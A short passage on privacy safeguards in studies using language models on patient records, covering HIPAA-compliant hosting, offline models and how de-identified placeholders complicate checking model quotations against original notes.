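To protect patients' privacy, Chen and colleagues used a version of Gemini that met HIPAA's requirements and sent it no patient identifiers. Nachbar and colleagues replaced patients' names and used an offline copy of Llama. Zhao and colleagues kept both the model and the records on the hospital's own network.

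De-identification also affects quotation checks. If the model reads "DATE_1", its quotation will match the edited copy of the note but not the original. The code has to keep a map between the two versions so that a reviewer with permission can see the original passage. The map and the stored quotations can contain patient information, so they need the same protection as the notes.
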